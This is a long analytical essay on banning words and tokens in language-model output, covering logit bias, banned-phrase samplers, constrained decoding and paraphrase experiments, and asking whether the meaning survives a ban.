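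AI Dungeon's developers ran into these problems on a larger scale, since they had to turn whatever players typed into token IDs. They say that most players did not understand tokens, and that even fewer would work out every token connected with a subject they wanted to avoid. Players were frustrated when subjects they thought they had banned kept appearing. On newer models the bans had no effect. Banning "witch" removed only a few spellings, so a story could still go on about spells and covens. To a player who wanted to exclude the whole subject, this would have looked like evasion, although those other words had never been banned.

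With " Paris" and " par" suppressed, GPT-3 replied "France is a country". This is the opposite kind of failure, because the reply stayed on topic but didn't answer the question.

### Shining eyes

Some reports since 2025 have come from people who run open models on their own computers to write interactive fiction. These models often produce clichés, such as shivers running down spines and eyes sparkling with mischief, and users share lists of phrases for a banned-phrase sampler to block. In *Banned tokens list*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that was online by March 2025, the user Bruhmomentis reported that a model had got around the bans on "eye" phrases by writing the Spanish word "ojos". The list's maintainer called this a classic problem. Other models had made typing errors such as "eyeglinted", and one had begun to add a colour to the eyes, which broke up the banned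 string.

"Eyeglinted" is the least interesting of the three, since it only drops a space that the filter needed for a match. "Ojos" is harder to dismiss because English fiction rarely switches into Spanish for a single noun, so the surrounding words do little to make it likely. It doesn't look or sound like "eyes", but it has the same meaning. That suggests the model connects words of the same meaning across languages, although it doesn't show that the model had planned to mention eyes before it reached that point in the sentence. The discussion also leaves out the model's name and how many replies the user read before finding one with "ojos".

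The maintainer explained that the probability of the phrase was too high and that the model was "SURE" of what came next. His remedy was to start the ban further back. Sukino explains why in *Sukino's Guides and Tips for AI Roleplay*, first published in February 2025 and revised in April 2026. If the user has banned "shiver" and the model writes "and sent shivers down her spine", the sampler goes back to the start of "shivers" but leaves "and sent" in place. The sentence then has to continue with something that can be sent, such as shudders, jolts or sparks. Sukino therefore advises banning "sent shiver" instead, so that the sampler removes the verb too.

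| Cliché | Entries in Sukino's list | How the list covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Shining or glinting eyes | 80 | five openings (such as "her" and "his"), singular or plural, eight endings |
| Shivers | 13 | forms of "send" before the noun, or "down", "run" and "up" after it |

The entries in the table come from Sukino's list, and their number shows how much a ban has to cover to remove one stock image. They also bear on why the image persists. If a jolt replaces a shiver only when "and sent" is still on the page, then the words already written mostly explain the persistence. If the model still described a thrill of fear with the whole clause banned, a content plan would be more plausible. Sukino says the list works well, which favours the first explanation, but gives no outputs from before and after a longer ban.

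One entry runs against the idea that a meaning survives when its wording is banned. Sukino bans phrases about fidgeting with "the hem of" something because models tend to use them to give characters a shirt, skirt or dress that they were not wearing. The ban makes sense if the phrase brings the garment into the story, as it seems to here. If the model were already going to include the garment, it would mention it in other words.

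Phrase bans also have side effects. A ban on "led with" also blocks "filled with", so the sampler has to complete "fil" in some other way. A ban on "steeling h" would stop the model from naming a faction called the Steeling Hearts. Sukino warns users not to paste the list into software that can ban only single tokens, because doing so would break the model.

### Schmalbach's word list

Most of these users report one or two outputs. In 2026, Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, counted words across eight complete AI-generated articles to test whether a token bias could make machine-written prose sound more human. *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words* describes how he had DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, edit each article twice with the same instructions. One run had no bias, and the other put a bias of -8 on the tokens of words that AI-generated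 text overuses.

The source articles contained 264 of the watched words, and 180, or about two thirds, were left after editing with the bias. This is surprising at first, because a bias of -8 divides a token's odds by about 3,000. At temperature one, a word that the model would have chosen 99% of the time drops to about 3%, and a word needs an initial probability of 99.97% to keep an even chance. Probabilities that high are plausible in this task, because the model was given the source text and mostly copied it. The edited articles shared 98.2% of their five-word sequences with the originals without the bias, and 89.6% with it. Gaps in the list are a less likely cause, since every watched word disappeared when Schmalbach tried a bias of -100.

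Another reason that setting was useless is that the model repeated the same text until it reached the output limit. Between -4 and -12, stronger penalties did not consistently remove more of the words.

Seven of the eight articles edited with the bias kept their facts, names and degrees of certainty. In the eighth, the model changed a name or other entity and dropped the hedge "appears", which turned a tentative observation into an assertion. A separate review of the prose found three articles better than their sources, four no worse and one worse. In the worse one, "That detail matters because" had become "That details why". Schmalbach accepted six of the eight, compared with seven of the eight edited without the bias. With so few articles, a difference of one could easily be chance.

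The seven faithful articles are weak evidence that meaning survives a ban, because the prompt contained the whole article and told the model to preserve every claim in it. The model could refer to that text at each step, so it didn't need to retain the content while the words changed. A simple explanation for the bad sentences, close to Schmalbach's own, is that the bias identifies which tokens to avoid but carries no information about which substitutes are grammatical or whether a hedge is needed.

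Schmalbach also tried banning words in the prompt with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. Five articles edited under ordinary instructions contained a total of 11 watched words and all kept their meaning. Another five, edited with a list of 93 words to avoid, contained only one watched word, but two of them lost or changed information. He warns against comparing this with the DeepSeek trial, which used a different model and different articles. The result suggests that a model can damage a text even when the ban is in its prompt.

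Reading a ban also doesn't guarantee a thoughtful substitute. In May 2025 a novelist using Sudowrite, an AI tool for fiction writers, complained in *basic feature we badly need*, a thread of user requests, that the AI kept comparing feelings to a "physical blow". When told never to use the phrase, it wrote "physical force". The model had the forbidden phrase in its prompt and changed one word, much as it might have under a silent ban.

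### Where a silent ban still works

Schmalbach couldn't use a token bias on GPT-5.6 Sol because the model doesn't accept one. He sent test requests to nine OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 Chat to the three versions of GPT-5.6, and all nine returned an unsupported-parameter error. The Responses API, which OpenAI now recommends for new projects, doesn't have the parameter, and neither does Anthropic's own API. He didn't test the GPT-6 models, which OpenAI now lists on a reference page that still describes the parameter.

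According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, the target of the dash list, on 17 February 2026. It set a date months later for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the original GPT-4, and it plans to shut down the general version of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Only customers who arrange dedicated capacity can now repeat Shapley's trials or the forum users' trials on the original models.

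Developers can use open-weight models without owning the hardware. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models hosted by many companies, still documents a logit bias from -100 to 100. On 29 July 2026 Schmalbach found 115 models there that were listed as supporting it, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K3 and Gemma 4 31B. Despite the listings, one host of a Qwen model rejected every request that contained a bias, and a host of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, accepted a ban of -100 and ignored it. An ignored ban is more dangerous for research than a rejected request, because an experimenter who didn't check would mistake the banned word's return for a workaround. To avoid this, Schmalbach fixed the request to one host and confirmed that a hard ban removed the words before he measured anything.

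### Bans that missed, and examples that nobody counted

In the Stack Overflow question *gpt4 logit bias not working as expected for multi token words*, a user called hello asked GPT-4 to say either "truly" or "falsely" and banned "Truly" and many fragments of it with a logit bias of -100. GPT-4 still answered "Truly". But the code looked up the token IDs with a program made for GPT-3, which has a different vocabulary, so most of the bans would have landed on unrelated tokens. A ban on the single letter "a" did work, most likely because both vocabularies give single letters the same IDs.

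OpenAI seems to have made the same mistake. The code in its help article *using logit bias to define token probability*, where "Once upon a" leads to "midnight dreary", sends the IDs 2435 and 640 to GPT-3.5 Turbo. A forum post, *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation*, points out that these are the old GPT-3 IDs, and that "time" and " time" are 1712 and 892 in the newer vocabulary. If OpenAI ran the code as printed, it banned two other tokens, so a ban on "time" can't explain why the model produced Poe's line.

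In the Paris example, Latitude writes that both tokens received a bias of -10, but the code printed beside the text gives " Paris" only -1. By Latitude's own figures, a bias of -1 would have left " Paris" the most likely token, at about 24% against about 3% for " France", and GPT-3 would have named the capital. The result is probably genuine and the code probably contains a mistake, but readers can no longer run it to check.

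User reports are also biased. Users have a reason to start a thread when they ban a word and find Spanish in an English love scene, but not when the ban removes both the word and the idea, as they wanted. Nobody can estimate from these reports how common either outcome is.

These reports also don't show how often the substitute would have appeared without a ban. That rate can be high. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the guessing game Taboo, in which players describe a word without using certain related words. With no ban in force, 24.7% to 34.0% of the models' descriptions still avoided every word the game forbids.

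## Experiments in which the meaning is fixed in advance

An experimenter who gives a model a text to translate or rewrite knows what the output should say. Anyone can then compare the original with what the model writes with certain words banned, and see how much of the content it preserved. The experimenter can also score every output, including the ordinary successes and failures that users rarely post.

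Researchers in machine translation ran such experiments before chatbots became common. They wanted paraphrases and better translations, and were not particularly interested in what a model intends. Their models were small and could do little except translate, so the results are dated, but they are based on far more outputs than most user reports, which include only one or two.

### Paraphrasing by banning words

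Hu, Rudinger and colleagues (2019), in *PARABANK*, set out to build a large collection of English paraphrases. They started with Czech sentences that each came with an English translation, called the reference. They trained a model to translate from Czech, then had it translate each sentence while banning some of the words in the reference. The reference and the new translation should mean the same thing. The model was given only the Czech sentence, so it had no information about which words were banned.

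With "misconceptions" banned, the model reworded the reference sentence "This myth involves three misconceptions" as "This myth has three false ideas". A ban on "okay" and several forms of "mean" turned "It didn't mean anything, okay?" into "It was nothing, all right?" These are better examples than most from the forums because the model preserved a whole proposition, and in the second it also changed the sentence structure. Other rewordings are clumsier, such as "What frequency do earthquakes happen?" for "How often do earthquakes occur?" when "occur" and "often" were banned.

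Some differences from the reference, however, are not workarounds. In the first example, the model also replaced "involves" with "has", although "involves" was allowed in that run. It would probably have used "has" without any bans. Hu and colleagues took the banned words from the reference rather than from the model's own first attempt, so some bans removed words that the model would never have used.

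Online workers judged how much meaning survived by rating paraphrases of 400 sentences for similarity to the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. At least three workers rated each paraphrase. A separate score, a version of BLEU, measured how many words and short sequences of words the paraphrase shared with the reference. A low score is desirable here because it means the paraphrase uses different wording.

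| Ban | Similarity in meaning | Overlap in wording (BLEU) | Grammatical and meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.63 | 34.10 | 81.75% |
| One word | 76.07 | 26.88 | 76.50% |
| Three words | 66.74 | 14.70 | 65.50% |
| Reference's first three words, at the start of the sentence only | 78.67 | 30.47 | 82.50% |

Banning one word lowered the overlap by about a fifth and similarity by less than four points. Banning three lowered the overlap by more than half and similarity by about a sixth. The wording changed much more than the meaning, at least in the workers' judgment. Workers gave a reference almost 100 when they rated it against itself, but the model's translations scored about 20 points lower even with no words banned.

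The choice of banned words may explain part of the loss in similarity under the three-word ban. Hu and colleagues banned the most common eligible words in each sentence, which could include prepositions. In one of their examples, a ban on "for" and "to" changed "proud to work for them" to "really proud of working with them", which describes a different relationship. Short sentences also lost more similarity than long ones. With three words banned, similarity fell from 76.63 to 59.86 for five-word sentences, where few other words remained, and from 80.35 to 69.77 for forty-word sentences. When the ban applied only to the opening, the model could use the same words later in the sentence, and similarity hardly fell.

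Hu and colleagues used beam search, which develops several partial translations in parallel and can drop one that a ban has spoiled. This should reduce the distortion from banning words one step at a time, though it doesn't remove it.

### Banning the model's own first choices

In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) gave a model a paraphrasing task. The model translated a sentence from English into Czech, then had to translate it again without the content words it had used the first time. The test set had only 50 sentences, but each came with an average of 300,000 acceptable Czech translations. They scored the output against many of these to avoid penalising a good paraphrase just for its wording.

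Their score penalty is a mild negative logit bias on the tokens that would produce a banned word. A penalty of 1, equivalent to a bias of -1, removed 38% of the banned words when applied only at the point where a whole banned word would be complete. Quality hardly changed. The score from COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations, fell from 0.599 without a ban to 0.594. For more than a third of its content words, then, the model seems to have had another wording nearly as probable as its first choice, as surface form competition predicts.

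The remaining words were much harder to replace. Under the heaviest penalty, which subtracted 3 from the score of every fragment of a banned word, only 18% of the banned words were still present, but COMET fell to 0.120. Outright bans lowered it further, to -0.339 when the software discarded every partial translation that contained a banned fragment, and to 0.062 when it discarded only those that contained a complete banned word. A good part of the damage therefore came from losing fragments that also occur in other words.

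These numbers show that good alternatives run out, but not how much meaning is lost when they do. COMET scores drop for bad grammar as well as wrong content, and no human judged these outputs for meaning alone. The task was also severe. A human translator would probably produce some strange Czech too if the first choice for every content word in a sentence were banned at once.

In Jon and colleagues' other main method, learned constraints, the model's input contains the English sentence followed by a list of words to avoid, so the ban isn't silent. The model learned from training examples what such a list means. Jon and colleagues tested this method on a different task, in which they banned every word of the first translation that was missing from a human reference. BLEU rose from 30.9 to 38.5, an improvement here because the aim was to match the reference. But the ban list came from the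 reference, so it gave the model information about which of its words the human had not used. COMET fell slightly, from 0.607 to 0.597.

Only 9% of the banned forms still appeared in the new translations. But Czech words have many endings, and when Jon and colleagues reduced every word to its dictionary form, the figure rose to 34%. About a quarter of the banned words had reappeared with a different ending. The count of dictionary forms is slightly unreliable, since it gave 96% when there was no ban and the correct answer was 100%, but that error is too small to explain the difference.

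In one Czech sentence about the rapper Mac Miller, eight words were banned. The model reused four of them in another grammatical form and a fifth in an alternative spelling, "diskuzi" for "diskusi" (discussion). It replaced the other three with synonyms, such as "otevřenou" (open) for "upřímnou" (frank). This mixture suggests that the model used whatever alternative was available, and that minor changes of form were often the most available.

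A changed ending can also change what a sentence says. In a sentence about Michael Jackson, the model replaced "bodyguard" with the Czech for "personal guard" and "média" with the Czech for "means of communication", which kept the meaning. But to avoid "pěstoval", which means that he cultivated his eccentricities, it changed only the ending and wrote "pěstuje", which means that he cultivates them. The same sentence describes him as the late singer, so the present tense makes the statement false.

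Jon and colleagues tried to prevent such returns by training a model on word stems instead of full forms, but more banned words got through. Survival rose from 9% to 22% for exact forms and from 34% to 39% for dictionary forms. The gap between the two counts narrowed from 25 points to 17 only because the count of exact forms rose more.

In another case the model repeated the banned word unchanged. The English text described Qiddiya, a development near Riyadh, as an "entertainment city", in quotation marks. The model's first translation left out the quotation marks and used "útvarového", an odd choice that comes from a Czech word for a unit or formation. The ban list contained this word as two tokens, " útvar" and "ového", which spell it when it follows a space. The second translation included the opening quotation mark, so the word no longer came right after a space. The model then spelled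 it with four tokens, "ú", "t", "var" and "ového", which didn't match the list.

The English source had quotation marks, so a faithful translation should have them too. Adding them changed the token split as a side effect rather than as an ingenious evasion. The meaning that persisted was also wrong, because "útvarového" is a mistranslation. According to *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023), language models occasionally assemble a continuation from smaller pieces even when the vocabulary contains the whole word.

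### *The Great Gatsby* without the letter "e"

A larger ban leaves fewer small changes of form available. In *Gatsby without the 'E'*, Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* without the letter "e", the most common in English. Their best results came from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta.

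The prompt stated the ban. When a first prompt contained only an instruction to rewrite the text without the letter "e", the models often deleted the letter from words. The final prompt included instructions to avoid words containing it and to preserve the meaning as far as possible. The software also blocked every token with an "e" in it. For each paragraph, Llama 3 produced ten versions, and the software kept the one most similar to the original.

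To measure similarity, a separate small model turned each paragraph into a list of numbers, or vector, meant to represent its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Identical texts score 1. Llama 3's version scored 0.71, while the novel with every "e" deleted scored 0.61. That second text begins "In my youngr and mor vulnrabl yars my fathr gav m som advic". A reader can restore almost every word, so it keeps nearly all the meaning, yet it scored lower than a paraphrase that may not. Llama 3 turned the same sentence into a remark that the narrator's father always had a lot of wisdom to pass on to his son, leaving out the particular piece of advice that the narrator has been turning over in his mind ever since.

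Other passages from the rewritten first page keep the subject matter but change who did what or other details. Fitzgerald's narrator introduces a quotation from his father with "he told me". Both "he" and "me" contain the forbidden letter, and Llama 3 wrote "I told him", which swaps the speaker and the listener. "My dad said" would have been accurate and avoided the letter, and the model had used "my dad" one sentence earlier. The narrator's return from the eastern United States becomes a return to India, and his old Dodge becomes an old Ford. In the novel his dog runs away, but in the rewritten version his Finnish housekeeper seems to run away instead.

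One would expect these errors if the model chose substitutes partly by association. India is associated with the East and a Ford with a Dodge, much as waffles are with Belgians. A vector for a whole paragraph may barely reflect who told whom, so the similarity score can miss the errors that matter most for deciding whether a proposition was preserved.

Choosing the most similar of ten versions did little to inflate the reported similarity. On the first 200 paragraphs, removing both this selection and the beam search lowered similarity only from 0.69 to 0.68. Removing the extra training on pairs of paraphrased sentences lowered it to 0.30, so preserving the content under this ban depended heavily on that training.

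Balasubramanian and colleagues then repeated the exercise with other letters and groups of letters. Banning any one of the sixteen rarest letters, up to "u", which makes up 3.6% of English text, gave much the same similarity. With stronger bans, similarity fell steadily as the excluded share of text grew, and beyond about 40% the output was little better than noise. With all five vowels banned, the model printed brackets. They call the decline exponential in their introduction, but describe it as linear in the later discussion and in an appendix graph. In a linear decline, each further percentage point of excluded text lowers similarity by the same amount, whereas in an exponential decline it lowers similarity by the same proportion of what remains. Either way, the content is lost gradually, with no sign of a threshold below which it survives intact.

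The flat stretch at the beginning is less reliable than it looks. The sample output for "u" is Fitzgerald's sentence with "you" and "just" still in it, so the ban evidently failed there. If that happened often, the score for "u" is too high. In the sample for "q", the model changed several words even though the original sentence contains no "q". Some of the distance from the original therefore comes from simply asking for a rewrite.

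### Larger bans and a guessing game

A vocabulary limit can rule out far more words than a ban on one letter. *Right at My Level* (2026) describes a test in which models had to rewrite Wikipedia passages using only words that a language learner would know, without leaving anything out. The prompt stated the limit, but no software enforced it. At the easiest level of English, the share of permitted vocabulary was 20.2% in the original passages and averaged 42.6% in the models' rewrites. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, reached 45.1%. When the models could not keep all the content within the permitted vocabulary, they mostly used words outside the limit.

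None of the automatic scores in these experiments shows that a reader would get the message. The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues comes closer, because success depends on someone guessing the word the model describes. They used cards from an Italian edition of the game and two fairly small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model has to convey the target word on the card, so the content is fixed before the model writes anything.

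People identified the target from 38.10% of the descriptions written under token bans, which also covered related forms of the forbidden words. When the prohibition was in the prompt instead, they identified it from 23.44%. People guessed 85% of the targets from descriptions that other people had written with time to think, though on different cards. Descriptions written under a token ban clearly convey some content to human readers, but much less than those written by people. Candussio and colleagues don't state whether the prompt also listed the forbidden words during the token bans, so the bans may not have been imposed without warning.

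Human guessers saw no unrestricted descriptions, so the ban's effect on guessing has to be estimated from automatic guessers. With Gemma as both writer and guesser, the target's first token was among the ten most likely guesses for 24.7% of unrestricted descriptions and about 17% of those written under a token ban. When gpt-oss-20b wrote without a reasoning stage, the rate rose under the ban, from 17.5% to about 24%. This rise overstates the improvement, because the ban didn't cover the target word, and the share of descriptions that revealed the answer by using it also rose, from 12.9% to 17.5%.

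The experiment also measured language switching, which users had reported only as an anecdote. Under the token bans, 6.35% of the descriptions that people read switched from Italian to another language, while those written under the prompt prohibition stayed in Italian. The Spanish "ojos" in an English love scene may therefore be part of an uncommon but regular pattern.

Some descriptions were fluent and completely wrong. For "semolino", the Italian for semolina, Gemma described a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear. The ban may not have caused this error, because a model of this size may not have been able to describe semolina well even without it. Unlike translation, Taboo gives the model a target word and relies on the model's own knowledge of the thing to describe it.

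### The source is still there

In translation and rewriting tasks, the experimenter supplies the meaning, which makes it easy to check. But these tasks are poor evidence of a content plan because the model has access to the source at every step, as with Schmalbach's articles.

"False ideas" may owe even more to the source. A common Czech expression for misconceptions is "mylné představy", literally "mistaken ideas". Hu and colleagues don't print the Czech sentence, but if it contained that expression, the model only had to translate it more literally. The English phrase could then reflect the Czech wording rather than a new way of expressing the meaning.

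An older study of word substitution, *Always Keep your Target in Mind* (Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues, 2022), tested models that propose replacements for a word in a sentence, such as "automobile" for "car" in "My daughter purchased a new car". When the original word is hidden from the model, its proposals fit the sentence but often have nothing to do with that word, since a daughter can purchase many things. Giving the model information about the word makes the replacements substantially better. In *ParaLS* (2023), a paraphrasing model receives the whole sentence, and its highest-ranked tokens at the position of the original word already tend to preserve the sentence's meaning without any ban, so banning the first of them would just promote another.

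Translation also goes wrong when a model makes little use of its source. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to translations by Llama 2 and a related model, Tower. The prompts contained five worked examples before the sentence to translate. In one failure, the sentence itself contributed only about a quarter as much as the first example, and the model copied that example's translation. The output therefore kept the content of the example the model was drawing on instead of the content of the sentence it was supposed to translate.

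A model can lose the meaning of a sentence even with the source in view. Hu and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite English sentences directly, and on a sample of 100 sentences its similarity score was 86.25 without a ban and 63.35 with three words banned. It rewrote "Hey, it's nothing to be ashamed of" as "Hey, there's nothing you can do about it" in one case. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) reports that the source contributes less as a translation gets longer, while the words already written contribute more. Late in a sentence, some of the content may therefore reach the next word through the model's own earlier output. The model reads that output as text, so this is still not evidence of a hidden plan.

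When a model continues a memorised passage, the content comes from its training data rather than the prompt. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the first 50 tokens of passages from their training data and let them continue. The software blocked any token that would complete a run of ten tokens found repeatedly in that data. On average, this made the continuations much less similar to the real ones, but the models sometimes produced near copies with a misspelling, different spacing, or "&" in place of "and". Tests for copying now look for near copies too. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses four measures of near copying and two of exact copying.

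The near copies show that content can survive a silent ban even when the model has no source text to consult. The model doesn't need a plan to produce them either. The filter might change only about one token in ten, and the surrounding words still match the memorised passage, so they lead the model back to it.

A defender of content plans can reply that a translation model has one, in a sense. The kind that Hu and colleagues used processes the whole Czech sentence before it writes any English, and the resulting internal states influence every English word. Banning an English word doesn't change those states. If they represent the sentence's meaning, they meet the definition of a content plan, although the model took the content from the source and didn't choose it. But they might only record which Czech words occurred, and the model might have separately learned the English equivalents of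 each. An experimenter could learn more by changing the source partway through. Suppose the model has written "This myth has three", and the experimenter replaces the Czech sentence with one about three heroes. If the model still wrote "false ideas" with "misconceptions" banned, it would have kept the original content itself, since neither the new source nor the English words so far would supply it.

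## Experiments that vary how the ban is enforced

If a model writes "photosinthesis" when it can't write "photosynthesis", the misspelling could come from the model or from the program that enforces the ban. Running the same model on the same tasks under different kinds of enforcement can distinguish these two causes.

### Twenty-five pieces, each without a vowel

Melcer and colleagues made this comparison with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They gave it five tasks: write a story, describe elephants, explain how to tie a tie, critique the *Mona Lisa* and summarise the history of artificial intelligence. The model did each task five times, avoiding a different vowel each time, and it wrote all 25 pieces with each of four methods. No piece could be longer than 200 tokens.

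The prompt also stated the rule, as it did when Balasubramanian and colleagues had models rewrite *The Great Gatsby*. The instruction had very little effect by itself. Without enforcement, all 25 pieces received the lowest score for following the rule, which Melcer and colleagues gave automatically to any text containing the forbidden letter.

The other three methods differ in how far they go back after a violation. Step-by-step banning goes back one token. The software removes the token that contains the forbidden letter, draws another in its place and keeps everything before it.

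ASAp, which Kanghee Park and others introduced in 2024, throws away the whole rejected text and starts again from the beginning. It records every text it has rejected and adjusts the model's probabilities so that none of them can come up again, while all other texts keep their relative chances. The output has the same distribution as the model's original output conditioned on the whole string obeying the ban.

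Melcer and colleagues' own method, approximately aligned decoding, makes the same adjustment but tries to save part of the text. Starting from the first token, the software compares each token's adjusted probability with its old one. It keeps any token that has not become less likely. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old. It draws a replacement for the first token it rejects, and the model continues from there. The method tends to return to a recent point where the model had several plausible options.

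The invented numbers for "photosynthesis" (90% for " photos", then 99.9% for "ynthesis") illustrate the difference. Once the software has removed the full word, all other outputs together have a probability of 0.1009, of which outputs beginning with " photos" account for 0.0009. The adjusted probability of " photos" is therefore about 0.9%, and dividing this by the original 90% gives about 1%. After a violation, the software keeps " photos" about one time in a hundred and otherwise starts a different word, whereas a step-by-step ban always keeps it.

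| Method | Quality (1 to 5) | Respect for the spirit of the rule (1 to 3) | Model runs per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Step by step | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| Approximately aligned decoding | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

Step-by-step banning produced many of the oddities that users had reported. In the story without "e", a kindly "cobblep" "dwlt with his donk mulk". In the instructions for tying a tie without "i", inches became "unches" and the necktie a "necktube". The history of artificial intelligence without "a" mentions "computionl" models and uses Cyrillic letters that look like "a". Approximately aligned decoding mostly led the model to use other words. Its version of the same history opens with "intelligent technology", a reasonable substitute for "artificial intelligence" that contains no "a".

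The step-by-step story also gets worse as it goes on, until it reads "hd lvd n ths tow n yrs ag". *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes the general problem that applying a constraint one token at a time can lead to improbable text that is difficult or impossible to recover from. Each misspelling becomes part of the text that the model continues, which probably makes further misspellings more likely.

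The ratings support the same conclusion, but there are few of them. Four AI researchers who were not otherwise involved in the evaluation each rated 25 of the 100 texts without knowing which method had produced them. Each text had only one rater, so nobody can check whether the raters agreed. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the gaps between step-by-step banning and approximately aligned decoding are about 2.3 standard errors for quality and 2.5 for following the spirit of the rule. Chance probably doesn't explain the gaps, but I wouldn't put much weight on their exact size.

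ASAp's low scores mostly reflect how short its texts were. The software stopped after running the model 2,000 times, and by then ASAp had often produced only "To create" or "1". Almost any passage of 200 tokens contains the forbidden vowel, so a method that starts again each time makes little progress. This experiment therefore has no usable example of what exact conditioning would have produced.

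### A test with working programs

A second experiment by Melcer and colleagues avoids both problems. They had Starcoder2, an open-weight coding model, write Python while the software blocked names of nonexistent functions and variables. The model makes such errors rarely enough for ASAp to finish, and automatic tests show whether a program works, so the results don't depend on anyone's opinion.

On the 233 tasks where the choice of method changed at least one program, the 15-billion-parameter version passed the tests 21.4% of the time with no ban, 22.1% with step-by-step banning, 25.9% with approximately aligned decoding and 26.1% with ASAp. Step-by-step banning barely helped, probably because it blocked the wrong name only after the model had begun a line that needed it, so the model had to finish with a name that existed but often did the wrong job. The other two methods went back further,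 which let the model write a different line.

Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that step-by-step enforcement is still widespread in software that makes models produce valid data formats, and they describe another way it can fail. In JSON, a common data format, every opening brace needs a closing one. A model can keep opening braces, which the rule allows at each step, until it has no space left to close them and the output is useless.

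### Eight thousand clichés

Misspellings are thus largely a product of the sampler. Clichés are a harder case, because whatever the model writes instead is usually good English. Paech and colleagues (ICLR 2026) built a banned-phrase sampler to remove clichés.

Their program, the Antislop Sampler, records every token along with the probabilities of the alternatives. When a banned word or phrase appears in full, the program returns to its first token and lowers that token's probability:

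p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

The ban strength s runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which divides the probability by ten billion. Before renormalisation, this is equivalent to a logit bias of about −23s. The program then applies a min-p filter, which discards any candidate whose probability is below a set fraction of the leading candidate's, and draws again. If it draws the same token as before, it keeps the phrase and ignores it in later checks to avoid a loop.

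Paech and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the banned list. The model has written "The art of" and gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99, with "Mural" next at 0.0005. With s at 0.2, the program multiplies 0.99 by 10⁻², reducing it to 0.0099. "Mural" has about 5% of that probability, below the 10% the min-p filter requires, so "Tapestry" is the only candidate left and the program allows it.

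This result is sensible, since an essay on mural weaving would be no use to the user, but it depends on the settings. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.23 would bring "Mural" just above the 10% threshold, and the program would then choose it about 9% of the time. At 0.4, "Mural" would be about five times as likely as "Tapestry". The model's own probabilities are the same in all three cases, so an observer who saw only the outputs could mistake a change in the sampler for a change in the model's tendency to stay on its subject.

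For the main comparison, Paech and colleagues had Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model write stories from 1,000 prompts. GPT-5 scored the stories, which averaged 67.8 out of 100 with no ban. With 8,000 banned patterns, an ordinary token ban reduced the score to 28, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The Antislop Sampler removed every banned pattern, and its stories scored slightly higher than those written with no ban. However, it reduced generation speed by 69% to 96% with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 patterns.

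The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of going back, because the two methods banned different text. The token ban blocked the first token of every pattern, and with it many harmless words, whereas the sampler acted only on complete patterns. The score also doesn't measure whether meaning survived. GPT-5 judged spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality without an unrestricted version of the same story for comparison, so a story with an entirely different plot could have scored just as well.

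### Does another name for Elara mean the same thing?

Gemma's stories used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as human writing does. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess", and the acceptable replacements for "Elara" are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". All of them suit a princess, but none means the same as "Elara". The story has said nothing else about the character, so a new name has no other details to preserve. The word "Princess" is enough to explain why a name comes next.

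Descriptive clichés are different because their replacements might be good prose whether or not they keep the description. A model that can't write that someone's voice was "barely above a whisper" could write that she spoke almost inaudibly, which keeps the description, or that she shrugged, which doesn't. Paech and colleagues do not report how often each kind of replacement occurred.

The ban on sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" would allow a clearer check. The sampler completely removed this construction from the output of Qwen3-4B, another small open-weight model. Someone could record each rejected sentence and check whether its replacement still asserts Y. If it usually does, the claim has persisted without the banned construction.

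The sampler's settings file contains slight evidence for the plain explanation. It offers optional extra rounds of banning to catch overused phrases that emerge after the program bans the first set. This is what we would expect if a ban makes the model switch to its next most likely phrase, since that phrase would then appear in story after story and become a cliché too.

### Barring a random half of the vocabulary

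Operators usually choose banned words for a reason, and some have many more substitutes than others. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a ban that ignores meaning and marks machine-written text so that people can detect it later. Before each token, a program uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list of equal size. In the hard version, the model can use only green tokens.

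Anyone who knows the procedure can reconstruct the lists and check a text against them. People who write without knowing the lists use a red token about half the time, so they have only a 1 in 65,536 chance of writing 16 tokens in a row without one. *ClockMark* (2026) notes that Gemini and recent Claude models instead use watermarks that preserve the model's distribution, so these watermarks don't put half the vocabulary off limits.

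When a ban is random, having more alternatives makes it less likely that all of them are banned. If k different tokens would serve equally well at some point in a text, the chance that the red list contains all of them is 1/2ᵏ, which is 50% for one token and about 3% for five.

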